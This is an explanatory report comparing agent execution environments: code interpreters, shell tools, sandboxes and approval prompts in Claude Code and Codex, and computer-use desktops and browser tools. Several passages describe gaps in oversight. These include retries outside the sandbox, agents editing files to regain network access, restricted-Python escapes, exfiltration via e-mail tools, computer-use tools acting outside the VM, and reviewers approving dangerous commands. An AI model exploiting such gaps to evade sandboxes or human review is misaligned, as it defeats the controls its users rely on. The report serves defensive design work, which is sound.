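Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer provides the ID of an earlier one. Reusing a container preserves its files, but variables survive only with a 2026 version of the tool and programmatic tool calling. Anthropic saves the container's state after about five minutes of inactivity and can restore the container for up to 30 days after it was created.

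If a developer gives Claude both a code interpreter and a shell on another machine, Claude may act as if the two environments shared files and variables. Anthropic recommends explaining in the model's instructions that the two are separate.

### The limits of the hosted tools

Google offers two tools with almost the same name. One is part of the Gemini API, and the other belongs to a product called Agent Platform and works with any company's models (Google Cloud, *Code Execution*). The table gives the limits in the companies' documentation as of autumn 2026. Agent Platform's languages and memory come from Google Cloud's *Code Execution quickstart*, and OpenAI's network settings come from its *Containers* page.

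| | OpenAI Code Interpreter | Anthropic code execution tool | Gemini API code execution | Agent Platform Code Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python | Python and shell commands | Python | Python or JavaScript |
| Libraries | Not stated | Fixed set, including pandas, SciPy and Matplotlib | Fixed set of 37 | Fixed set of more than 100 |
| Memory | 1 GB by default, up to 64 GB | 5 GB | Not stated | 1.5 GB by default, or 4 GB |
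| Processors | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | 2 by default, or 4 |
| Time limit | Not stated | 90 seconds for each block of Python in programmatic tool calling | 30 seconds | Not stated |
| Network | Off, or only domains that the developer lists | None | Not stated | None |
| Lifetime | 20 minutes without use | 30 days from creation | Not stated | Up to 14 days, restarting with each run |

Loaded data can take up much more memory than the size of its file, so a file of a few hundred megabytes might use up all the memory in OpenAI's default container. A developer can avoid this by choosing a container with more memory at the start, since the limit applies for as long as the container exists. Agent Platform limits the files in each request or response to 100 MB in total.

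Time limits are easier to work around if the model knows about them. Anthropic's newest version includes the 90-second limit in the description that Claude reads, so Claude can plan for it. For example, Claude could split a five-minute simulation into several shorter blocks that each save their results for the next.

### What the closed design rules out

A *missing library* is a common obstacle. GeoPandas, which draws maps from geographic data, is in both of Google's sets but not on Anthropic's list. A program that imports it in Claude's container stops with an error, and Claude can't download it because the container has no internet access. Claude could still draw a simple map with Matplotlib, but it would have to write much of the geographic code itself.

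Users of ChatGPT's early interpreter could get around this by uploading a library's package file, which ChatGPT would install for the rest of the chat, as Willison found in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*. Willison (2026) later reported in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that ChatGPT could install packages itself through an internal OpenAI server, although its container still blocked other outgoing requests. By August, package installation no longer seemed to work in ordinary chats, according to a news.baeke.info (2026) summary of Willison's later tests. A package server like this also gives code inside the container something to attack, as the escape by OpenAI's agents showed.

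*Live web requests* fail for a similar reason. Agent Platform includes Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A program can import it without an error, but a request for today's exchange rates will fail because the sandbox has no network access. The usual solution is a separate search tool that runs outside the sandbox. Gemini can combine code execution with Google Search, and Claude can use code to filter search results before reading them.

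Gemini can write programs in *compiled languages* such as Go and C, but its tool can't run them. An agent asked to make a C program faster could suggest changes but couldn't compile the new version or measure its speed. The restriction applies only to programs the agent writes. NumPy contains compiled code but works because Google has already installed it.

A *long-running server* doesn't fit the design. For example, an agent might write a small website in Python and leave it running for a user to try. Gemini's tool would stop the program after 30 seconds. On Agent Platform, the user's browser couldn't reach the site because the sandbox has no network.

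If the interpreter has no network access, programs run by a hijacked agent can read the user's files but can't send them anywhere. This protection fails if the developer has also given the model an e-mail tool, because the model can print the files' contents in one call and e-mail them in the next.

### Restricted Python and isolated Python

A tool that accepts only Python may still let a program do much more than run Python code. Python's built-in *open* function can open any file that the user's account may read. Its standard library can also delete folders, connect to other machines and start other programs. Willison notes that ChatGPT's interpreter could already run shell commands when it accepted only Python, by using *subprocess*, the standard library module that starts programs. An agent with ordinary Python on an unprotected laptop therefore has most of the power of a shell.

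One solution is to restrict the language itself. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* describes this approach in smolagents, a library for building agents that write Python. By default, smolagents runs an agent's programs on the developer's own machine, but without using the normal Python interpreter. It converts each program into a *syntax tree*, which represents every operation and its parts. For the line *total = price * 3*, the tree contains an assignment with a multiplication inside it. A purpose-built interpreter then goes through the tree and carries out each operation itself.

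This lets the interpreter block any step. Hugging Face lets the developer list the libraries a program may import, and the interpreter rejects any operation it doesn't recognise. It also limits the total number of operations, so a program with an endless loop eventually stops.

Useful libraries can do things the filter is meant to prevent. If a developer forbids *open* but allows pandas, a library for analysing tables, code can still read files through pandas' own functions, which run as ordinary Python outside the filter. The developer would have to check everything each permitted library can do, including through other libraries it uses. Hugging Face said it had never observed any damage but warned that the method was "not watertight". Researchers have since reported escapes from restricted-Python sandboxes, including the one recorded in NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*.

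Restricted Python is still useful against accidents. It can block an import of the wrong library or stop an endless loop, and it needs no container or virtual machine. Hugging Face describes it as a first layer of security and offers stronger measures that take more work to set up. Restricted Python is a poor choice as the only protection against someone trying to escape.

Developers can also compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly. This keeps nearly all the language, but *subprocess* doesn't work, and libraries with compiled parts, such as NumPy, need WebAssembly versions.

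The alternative is to run unmodified Python inside a container or virtual machine. The code can then open any file and start any program that the container or virtual machine makes available. OpenAI and Anthropic run their hosted tools this way, which lets them offer ordinary Python libraries without checking every function for a way to read files. The security of these tools depends on how well the container or virtual machine isolates the code, and the choice of Python adds little protection.

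### How Anthropic's Python tool gained a shell

Once Python is running in an isolated environment, giving the agent a shell as well is a small step, which Anthropic took within a few months of launching its code execution tool. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the launch to 22 May 2025. That version ran only Python, in a container that had 1 GB of memory and expired after an hour. Anthropic presented it as a way to turn Claude into a data analyst, with uses such as financial projections and sales reports.

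On 2 September 2025, Anthropic announced the next version, whose technical name is dated 25 August 2025. It let Claude run shell commands, edit files directly and write code in other languages. To run Python, Claude writes a program to a file and starts it with a shell command. Two later versions, with names dated January and May 2026, added variables that persist between calls and the warning about the 90-second limit. The container now has five times as much memory and can last 30 days, but it still has no internet access.

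Anthropic has called all of these versions the "code execution tool", so a developer who remembers the Python-only version could easily underestimate what the current one allows. The current version is a shell environment without a network. Developers can tell the versions apart by their technical names, as *code_execution_20250522* accepts only Python and *code_execution_20250825* accepts shell commands.

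OpenAI offers developers Code Interpreter for Python and a separate shell tool. But in ChatGPT, the feature that began as Code Interpreter can also run shell commands. In January 2026, Willison got it to run programs in ten languages besides Python, including Ruby, Go and C++, though he could find no official documentation of the change.

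## Shell environments, which run any command

Programmers do much of their work by typing commands, so an agent with a shell can use the same tools. To fix a bug, it typically uses Git to copy the code and track changes, a package manager to install libraries, and a test runner to check that the program works.

### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an open-source JavaScript calendar program that skips 29 February. The agent first runs *git clone* with the project's address to download the code and its history. It then runs *npm install* to download the libraries the project requires. Finally, it runs *npm test* to run the project's tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the right answer.

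One test fails, and the test runner prints its name and the line where it stopped, then exits with a nonzero code, which usually signals failure. OpenAI's guide to its shell tool, *Shell*, tells developers to return the output of failed commands too, because the model needs it to decide what to do next. The agent searches the code for the function that counts the days in a month, corrects the leap-year rule and runs *npm test* again. If every test passes, the agent can save the change in Git and send it to the project for review.

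A closed code interpreter could do very little of this:

| Step | Typical command | In a Python-only interpreter with no network |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the program | *git clone* | Impossible; the user would have to upload the files |
| Install its libraries | *npm install* | Impossible |
| Run its tests | *npm test* | Impossible for JavaScript; possible for a Python project if its libraries are already there |
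| Fix the fault | Any command that edits a file | Possible, once the user has uploaded the file |
| Run the tests again | *npm test* | Impossible for JavaScript, as before |
| Send the fix for review | *git push* | Impossible |

An agent with only the interpreter might guess the right correction but couldn't check it. Copying, installing and sending also need a network connection, so they would fail in a shell without one, such as Anthropic's current code execution tool.

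### What OpenAI's shell tool added

The shell tool that OpenAI presented in March 2026 runs in a hosted container, like the company's Python-only Code Interpreter. The container comes with Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser), Java, PHP, Ruby and Go. Servers can keep running between commands, so an agent that has fixed the calendar could start the program's website with one command, then request the February page with the next to check whether the 29th appears.

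Xu and colleagues explain that when the model proposes several commands at once, OpenAI's service runs them at the same time in separate sessions. One session could run a slow set of tests while another searches the code. The service passes on output as the programs produce it, so the model can decide whether to wait, run something else or move on.

The model sets a limit on each command's output and sees only the beginning and end of anything longer. This suits test runners, which usually print their totals last, but the details of a failure may be in the part that was cut. To find them, the agent can save the output to a file and search it. On long jobs even short outputs add up, so OpenAI trains its recent models to condense the earlier conversation when the context window is nearly full.

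OpenAI's hosted shell can't run every command. It doesn't support interactive terminals, so an agent has to supply the answers to an installer's questions in advance. It also doesn't allow *sudo*, which runs a program as the administrator and is needed for many system-wide installations.

The network is off by default. The calendar repair would therefore fail at its first step unless an administrator had added the necessary sites to the organisation's *allowlist*, which lists the only destinations the container may contact, and the developer had also named them in the request. OpenAI's example allows GitHub and the two sites that supply Python packages.

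### A hosted container or the user's own machine

In a hosted container, the agent sees only what someone has put there, and the user keeps the original files. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in such a container and works in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install the project's libraries, and it holds any passwords the installation needs. Codex then removes the passwords, and the agent starts work, by default with no internet access. The agent could still run the calendar's tests because the libraries would already be installed.

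The container lacks much of what a programmer uses. A company's test database may be reachable only from its office network, and recent edits may exist only on one laptop. For such cases, OpenAI's shell tool has a local mode, in which the developer's own software runs the commands on a machine the developer chooses.

The best-known coding agents, including Claude Code and the standard version of Codex, run on the user's machine. They work on the real project, so the user can watch the files change and try the program immediately. But a command that empties the wrong folder may destroy work that exists nowhere else, and the same computer probably holds private keys and family photographs.

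Operating-system rules can restrict a shell agent while it runs in the user's normal environment, so an agent on a Mac can still build and test a Mac application. A local microVM isolates the agent more strongly but usually runs Linux, and Prasakis acknowledges that his SideKernel is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications.

Docker's sandboxes also use local microVMs. The user decides in advance which files, network addresses and passwords the agent gets, and can delete the microVM if something goes wrong. Prasakis found that Docker Sandboxes automatically shares the current folder and that changes pass in both directions. Deleting the microVM therefore removes software the agent installed in it but doesn't restore project files the agent deleted, so Docker's claim that this leaves "nothing to roll back on your host" is too strong.

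Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel both run the coding agent's own software inside the microVM. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes keeping the agent, which can be Claude Code, Codex or Pi, outside the sandbox and running only its commands inside. Every command runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. Willison's company, Prime Radiant, released three prototypes, built on WebAssembly, Apple's container software and a QEMU virtual machine.

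### The default rules in Claude Code and Codex

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code leaves it off until the user types */sandbox* or changes a setting.

The table compares the two sandboxes for work on the user's own machine. Its rules come from the companies' documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's guide to the sandbox in Claude Code.

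| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| What commands can change | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, which includes temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer, including files with passwords and keys | Files, except those that the user's rules make unreadable |
| Network | No sites allowed at first; each new one needs approval | Off; commands that need it require approval |
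| Protected files inside the project | Claude Code's settings, Git's configuration and hooks, and several startup files | Everything in Git's own folder, and Codex's settings |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows | Directly or inside WSL2 |

Under either set of rules, the agent could edit the calendar and run its tests inside the sandbox, but *npm install* would need approval to download anything new. Codex would also need approval to save the finished change in Git, because its sandbox blocks writes to the folder where Git records changes. Claude Code protects only the parts of that folder that could make Git run other programs, so Claude can save the change from inside the sandbox.

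Codex also checks whether Git or a similar system is tracking the folder. If not, it recommends starting in a mode where the agent can read files but needs approval to change them. This is sensible because Git can restore an earlier version of a file the agent has damaged.

The sandbox's limits apply to every program a command starts. If a test runner launches a second program, that program can't write outside the permitted folders either. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude reads and edits files through separate tools in the harness, which follow their own permission rules. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder of private keys, Claude's file-reading tool may still be able to open it.

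Claude Code has two more gaps that users might not expect. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. And when a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. A person or an automated check normally has to approve the retry, but a rule that always allows the command also allows the retry. Users can close both gaps in the settings.

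The file limits also protect the network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a hijacked agent that could change any file could tamper with the system and give itself network access. Claude Code's sandbox relies heavily on its network limits, because commands inside it can read the user's private keys unless the user has blocked access to them.

### Approval prompts

A harness can ask the user before each action instead of relying on a boundary. Claude Code originally worked this way. It could read files freely and run a few harmless commands, such as one that prints text, but it asked before nearly everything else. In principle this is very flexible, since a person can tell a sensible deletion from a disastrous one, but it depends on the person reading the prompt.

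In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic didn't say how it made the comparison, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. But fewer prompts could make developers more likely to pay attention to each one.

Users stop reading frequent permission prompts because nearly all the commands are harmless and checking each one interrupts other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but when Claude presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge than a line of shell code.

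Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

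The decline is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention, but even the fresher testers missed about five commands in six, so fatigue can't explain all the misses. The testers may also have been less careful than at work because none of their own files were at risk.

Other evidence suggests that real users are not very careful either. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without a close look. Many people remove the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Among active users, 43% had rules that always allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node.js. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can start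 any other program.

Even a careful reader can't always tell from a command's text whether it is safe. For example, *npm test* runs whatever the project's files specify, and a stranger may have written those files. Once the command is running, only a sandbox can restrict it.

Anthropic has since replaced most approval prompts with a classifier model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have used this *auto mode* since August 2026. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they stopped.

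These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. They show that auto mode reviews commands better than a distracted person does, but it still let through 11% of commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, so it can't replace a boundary. Unlike file rules, the classifier can reject a harmful action inside the permitted folder. For instance, before a Git command that could discard unsaved changes, it checks whether there are any. Anthropic lets users combine auto mode with the sandbox, which seems the better choice for work on important files.

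In its default mode, Codex works freely inside a sandboxed workspace and asks the user for permission before going beyond it. An optional automatic reviewer can answer those requests in the user's place, but it doesn't examine actions that stay inside the sandbox.

### Who uses a sandbox

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed developers about the obstacles they face, and he published the results in October 2026.

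Of the survey's 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Twenty-six of those 68 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried. The most common choices among those 26 were Docker Sandboxes (12) and full virtual machines (9).

The 33 current and former users could report several obstacles:

| Obstacle | People who reported it |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, preferences and logins again from scratch | 8 |
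| Getting network connections to work, including to servers inside the sandbox | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox in the first place | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Of the seven who had given up, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Difficulty was a much less common reason among the people who had never used a sandbox. Of those 35, 21 had never considered using one, 11 didn't know of any good options, and only 4 had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. An easier product might keep the people who try one, but it wouldn't reach most of the others unless it were on by default.

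Prasakis treats the results as informal signals. He found his respondents through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community, and Georgia Tech's online groups. A third of them worked in cybersecurity, so he thinks the true share of sandbox users is probably well below 38.2%. The figure could also be too low, because seven of the people who had "never" used an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, and some of them may have been using one. Only 33 people described obstacles, so the order of the top three could easily change in another sample.

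### Testing five local sandboxes

Prasakis turned the three main obstacles into 23 tests. He applied them to sandboxes that run on a Mac, use a microVM and offer a shell for coding agents. Six products qualified, but he couldn't get one, VibeBox, to work on either of his Macs.

Each test checks whether the sandbox has a built-in way to do a particular task. In one networking test, Prasakis started a small web server inside the sandbox and tried to open it from the Mac without restarting anything. In a file-sharing test, he tried to copy an image on the Mac and paste it into Claude's session. In a setup test, he installed a Python library, restarted the sandbox and checked whether the library was still there.

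| Obstacle | Tests | Docker Sandboxes | SideKernel | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing files | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Networking | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting up the environment | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 19 | 19 | 12 |

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel had equal totals but different strengths. Docker Sandboxes was the only product that listed the sites the agent had contacted, and it let users permit some sites while blocking the rest. SideKernel could only block everything except Claude's own connection, but it did better on everyday convenience, such as copying and pasting or opening a server from the Mac automatically.

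None of the five products notified programs inside the sandbox when Prasakis edited a shared file on the Mac. Many development tools wait for this notification before they rebuild a program or reload a web page, so the user may have to restart them by hand.

The scores may be biased because Prasakis designed the tests himself and was comparing his own product with its competitors. He tried to limit the bias by fixing the criteria in advance and accepting any documented feature, however awkward. In one case he was more lenient with competitors than his written definition allowed. He passed three that need a command on the Mac to get a file from outside the shared folder into the sandbox, although the definition required this to work without one.

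Every test also counts equally, so pasting an image adds as much to the score as blocking the network. None of the tests includes an attempt to break out of a sandbox, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

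## Virtual desktops, worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard

A shell is little use for a program that has no commands or API, only windows, menus and buttons. Suppose a small company keeps its accounts in an old program of this kind and wants an agent to enter a supplier's invoice for £1,830. The agent has to find the right box on the screen, click on it and type, as a clerk would.

### One click from start to finish

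The harness first captures the screen and shrinks the picture to a size the model accepts. Anthropic's sample code limits the picture to 1,568 pixels on its longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 1512 by 982 pixel screen has 1.48 million pixels, so the code multiplies both sides by 0.88, the square root of 1.15/1.48, and the model receives a 1330 by 864 pixel picture.

The model then chooses an action and, for a click, a position in the picture. If the box for the amount is near the middle, the model might choose a point 665 pixels from the left and 432 from the top. The harness divides both numbers by 0.88 to undo the shrinking and clicks 756 pixels from the left and 491 from the top of the real screen.

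The accounting program takes a moment to respond. Anthropic's example waits half a second after a click, and Claude can request a pause of up to five minutes while an application loads. The harness then takes another screenshot. If it shows a cursor in the box, the model can type the amount.

OpenAI uses the same loop for its click-and-type tool. In its documentation, OpenAI warns developers that a request marked "completed" is one the model has finished writing, and that their application still has to carry it out.

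With the code-writing method that OpenAI prefers for GPT-6 Astra, the model writes a short Python program using PyAutoGUI, a library for moving the mouse and pressing keys. One program can fill in ten boxes with a loop. The model still needs screenshots to find the boxes, and OpenAI instructs it to inspect the screen before acting and again after a short group of actions.

### Where a step goes wrong

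Anthropic describes the usual faults but doesn't say how often they happen. Some come from shrinking the screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code reduces the 3456 × 2234 screen of a 16-inch MacBook Pro to about 1372 × 887, so each pixel in the screenshot replaces more than six on the screen. A 3 in small type may then look like an 8, and the agent could enter £1,880 for an invoice of £1,830. The accounting program would accept either amount, so no error message would reveal the mistake.

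Claude can zoom in, which makes the harness capture part of the screen at full resolution. This helps when Claude can tell that text is illegible, but it has little reason to zoom when it misreads a digit that looks clear. A developer can reduce the risk of such errors by asking about a specific part of the screen. In Claude Code, where users can't change the size of the screenshot, Anthropic suggests enlarging the text in the application.

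An unexpected dialog causes a different kind of error. If the accounting program opens a dialog about saving the previous invoice just after the harness captures the screen, the dialog won't appear in the model's screenshot. The model may then type the amount into the dialog and press Return, which could select the default answer. Sending several actions at once makes this more likely, because the model plans all of them from one screenshot. Stopping at the first failure doesn't help, because typing into the wrong window isn't treated as a failure.

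Claude also sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. Anthropic suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step, describe it in one sentence and try again if the step failed. This makes the work slower and more expensive.

The pattern of missed clicks helps to find the cause. If they all miss in the same direction, the harness is probably not converting the coordinates. In the invoice example, an unconverted click would land 91 pixels to the left of the box and 59 above it. The error shrinks towards the top left corner of the screen, so a developer who tests only a menu there might not notice it. If clicks land in the right area but miss a small button, the picture has probably lost too much detail or has the wrong proportions.

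Some controls are hard to operate even with accurate coordinates. Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts when Claude has trouble with drop-down lists and scroll bars, and warns that complicated spreadsheet work may take several attempts.

The last common problem is timing. A screenshot taken while a page is loading may show the old page or half of the new one, and an agent that thinks its click failed may click "Submit" again. *Computer use*, a guide from E2B, which provides desktops for agents, has a simplified example that captures the screen as soon as the previous action returns, which would often be too early with a slow program. A fixed pause of half a second is too short for some pages and longer than necessary for others. Shell commands mostly avoid this problem because they normally return when their work is done.

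### The software a desktop needs

A shell environment can consist of little more than a kernel, a shell and some command-line programs. A desktop adds several parts, each with its own risk:

| Part | Examples | What it does | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display server | Xvfb | Draws the screen and passes on mouse and keyboard input | With the common X11 system, one program can usually read another's windows and keystrokes |
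| Window manager and panel | Mutter, Tint2 | Arrange windows and provide a taskbar | More code that may contain flaws |
| Browser | Firefox | Displays websites | Runs code from every site the agent visits |
| Office programs | LibreOffice | Open documents and spreadsheets | Read complicated files that a stranger may have written |
| Remote viewing | VNC, KasmWeb | Lets a person watch the desktop or take control | Opens a connection through the sandbox's boundary |

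The first four parts mostly add risk inside the boundary. A website that exploits a flaw in Firefox can run code in the sandbox without deceiving the model. The attacker may then gain access to the files and logged-in accounts there, and can start looking for a way through the isolation layer.

Remote viewing is riskier because it crosses the sandbox boundary. The viewing program outside processes pictures and messages from the sandbox, so any flaw in it adds to the attack surface. Outsiders can also get in through the connection if the developer leaves it unprotected. *Computer Use*, from Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes server system, describes a ready-made environment with a VNC desktop, a code editor, a Python notebook and a terminal. A single web page gives access to all four, so an intruder who reached it could run commands as well as watch the screen.

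In a virtual machine, a desktop may also need emulated hardware, such as a graphics card, a mouse and a sound card, which enlarges the attack surface. In 2015, researchers found that QEMU's emulated floppy-disk controller, which almost nobody needed by then, had a flaw that could let an attacker escape from a virtual machine.

A Linux desktop can avoid some of this exposure. Xvfb draws the screen in memory without a graphics card, and the harness can fetch screenshots over the network. The desktop can therefore run in a microVM without the emulated display that Windows and macOS desktops normally need.

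### Linux containers and full virtual machines

Cua's *How sandboxes work*, from a developer of desktop sandboxes, presents the choice between a Linux container and a full virtual machine as one between a fast start and a faithful copy of a real computer. Cua uses containers for Linux desktops, Apple's virtualization software for macOS, and QEMU or Microsoft's Hyper-V for Windows. Isolation and licensing also differ:

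| | Desktop in a Linux container | Full Windows or macOS virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Runs Linux programs, but the host determines how the kernel and devices behave | Runs the real operating system with its own kernel and hardware model |
| Start time | Shorter, because the host's kernel is already running | Longer, because a whole operating system has to boot |
| Isolation | Shares the host's kernel | Has its own kernel, but adds emulated devices |
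| Licensing | Most Linux systems are free | Windows needs a licence, and Apple allows virtual copies of macOS only on its own computers |

Cua gives no start times. A container can start in a fraction of a second, but the display server, window manager and browser still have to load, so the agent may wait longer than the start times given for bare containers.

The program that the agent has to use often determines whether it needs a Linux container or a Windows machine. An accounting program made only for Windows won't run in a Linux container unless it works with compatibility software. To check a website in Firefox, a container is probably enough, and a Windows machine would add delay and cost for no benefit.

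Licensing matters most for macOS. Apple's license has long allowed only two extra virtual copies of macOS on each Mac, for purposes such as software development and testing. A company that wants a hundred macOS desktops at once so needs at least fifty Macs, while it could run a hundred Linux desktops on ordinary rented servers.

In either case, a developer can start each task from the same *image*, a description of the operating system, programs and files that a new desktop should have. This keeps open dialogs, old downloads and logins from earlier tasks out of the new one. Deleting the old desktop removes them, along with any results that nobody has saved elsewhere.

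### What only a graphical interface can reach

A desktop is most clearly useful for software with no command interface. Anthropic's examples include design tools, hardware control panels, and the iOS Simulator, which imitates an iPhone on a Mac. OpenAI's *Computer Use* adds settings that users can change only by clicking, and tasks that involve several applications.

Desktops also let an agent check how a program looks. A program can pass every automated test and still have a button that nobody can see. In one of Anthropic's examples, the bottom of a settings window disappears when the window is narrow. Claude narrows the window until the fault appears, takes a screenshot, corrects the layout code and looks again. With only a shell, it could read the layout code but would have to guess how the result looked.

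Websites that need a person's login are the third case. A script can log in to some of them, but others require the user to enter a code from their phone or go through a company's sign-in page. With a graphical browser, the agent can wait while the user signs in, then continue in the same session. A full desktop is necessary only if the task also involves other programs.

OpenAI now offers the visual checks in its cloud too. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* (2026) reported in December that Codex's cloud version could use a browser and a desktop inside its own environment. It can open a web application, reproduce a reported bug, change the code and check whether the bug is gone, even when the user's computer is off.

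Both companies recommend other methods where they exist. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. It tries a browser next and the screen last. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that collecting messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and causes more errors. In jxnl.co's *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (2026), an OpenAI engineer similarly advises readers to "use the narrowest tool that can finish the job".

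### Browser-only tools

Many tasks that seem to need a desktop take place entirely on websites. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer developers tools that control only a browser, without the office programs, file manager and other windows of a full desktop.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes how Claude can read a page as text. A browser keeps an *accessibility tree*, a list of the links, buttons and boxes on the page, which screen readers for blind people also use. The developer's software labels each item, so Claude might read a link named "Getting started" with the label *ref_2*. To open the link, Claude asks for a click on *ref_2*, and the software finds the link wherever it is on the page.

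This removes some errors that come from screenshots. If an advertisement loads and pushes the link down, a click at the old coordinates may hit the advertisement, but a click on *ref_2* still opens the link. If the link has disappeared, the software can return an error and Claude reads the page again, whereas a misplaced click on a desktop often produces no error.

The method works only when the tree properly describes what is on the page. Online drawing programs, videos and remote desktops inside a web page often appear in the tree as one blank area, so Claude has to use screenshots and coordinates, with their usual problems.

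A browser tool also lets a developer permit very specific actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent creates a visitor's badge for someone called Mira. The developer's code allows the agent to read the page, type "Mira" in one box and click one button, and blocks everything else.

Developers can apply similar rules to coordinates if they know what is on the page. Another OpenAI example allows left clicks only inside the rectangle of a control labelled "Show pickup details". The code checks the rectangle again just before the click, in case the page has moved. This works for a small page the developer knows, but would be hard for an unfamiliar program whose buttons the harness can't identify.

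Anthropic switches off four of the browser tool's 31 functions by default. One uploads files, and without strict limits a malicious page could get Claude to upload any file the developer's software can read. Another runs JavaScript with the page's full privileges, including access to its login cookies. The other two read the browser's error messages and network records, which can contain passwords or hostile text and aren't available in every browser setup.

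Confining an agent to a browser limits what it can do if it is hijacked. It can't open the accounting program, for example, although it can still misuse any website where it is signed in. The agent can still be hijacked, because it is likely to encounter prompt injections on web pages.

The companies' desktop apps offer users a similar choice. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announced a browser that has no access to the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords. Users can copy their logins into it one site at a time, but it leaves out banking, e-mail and single sign-on sites unless the user adds them. The alternative, Claude in Chrome, works in the user's own browser with the accounts already open.

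OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes the same two options, plus control of desktop applications. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser keeps its data separate and can wait while the user signs in. A separate browser protects accounts only until the user signs in to them there.

### Agents on the user's own desktop

The loop that works a virtual desktop can also control the computer on a person's desk, with that person's files, applications and accounts.

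On 16 April 2026, OpenAI added computer use to Codex on the Mac. MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026) reported that Codex had its own cursor and that several agents could work at once without disturbing the user. A Windows version followed in May (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*). It takes over the active desktop, which makes it harder for the user to keep working.

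Codex may avoid some of the errors that come from relying on screenshots. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* found that Codex could get more information from Mac applications and control them more precisely than agents that depend on screenshots and coordinates. Codex uses screenshots and coordinates only as a fallback.

Better control does not isolate the agent. Anthropic says that its own version, available in Cowork and Claude Code, has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that Cowork's agent runs in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac, but that its tools for clicking and typing act on the Mac itself. An attacker who hijacks the agent can therefore use these tools to reach the Mac without escaping from the virtual machine.

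Codex has the same kind of gap. Its sandbox limits which files its shell commands can change, but OpenAI warns that computer use can affect applications and system settings outside the project folder. If the user lets Codex control a text editor, Codex could presumably save a file where its shell commands can't.

Both companies rely mainly on permission for each application rather than on a sandbox. Codex requests permission before it first uses an application, and the user can choose to always allow it. In Claude Code, approval lasts for one session. The prompt includes a warning for applications with wide powers, such as Finder, which can read or change any file, and terminals, which are equivalent to a shell.

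OpenAI doesn't let Codex control terminals or itself, because this could bypass its security rules. Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve the Mac's security prompts. Claude Code, by contrast, lets Claude click in a terminal but not type there, and Claude can only look at browsers.

Granting permission by application is a crude control. A user who lets an agent use an e-mail program to find an invoice also gives it a way to send mail. One application can also open another. In Anthropic's example, a link in an e-mail opens in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the page from opening.

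Screenshots may also contain private information unrelated to the task. Claude Code hides other applications while Claude works and leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots. Excluding the terminal also keeps Claude from mistaking its own output for new information. Anything else visible in an approved application can reach the model, so both companies advise users to close sensitive applications first.

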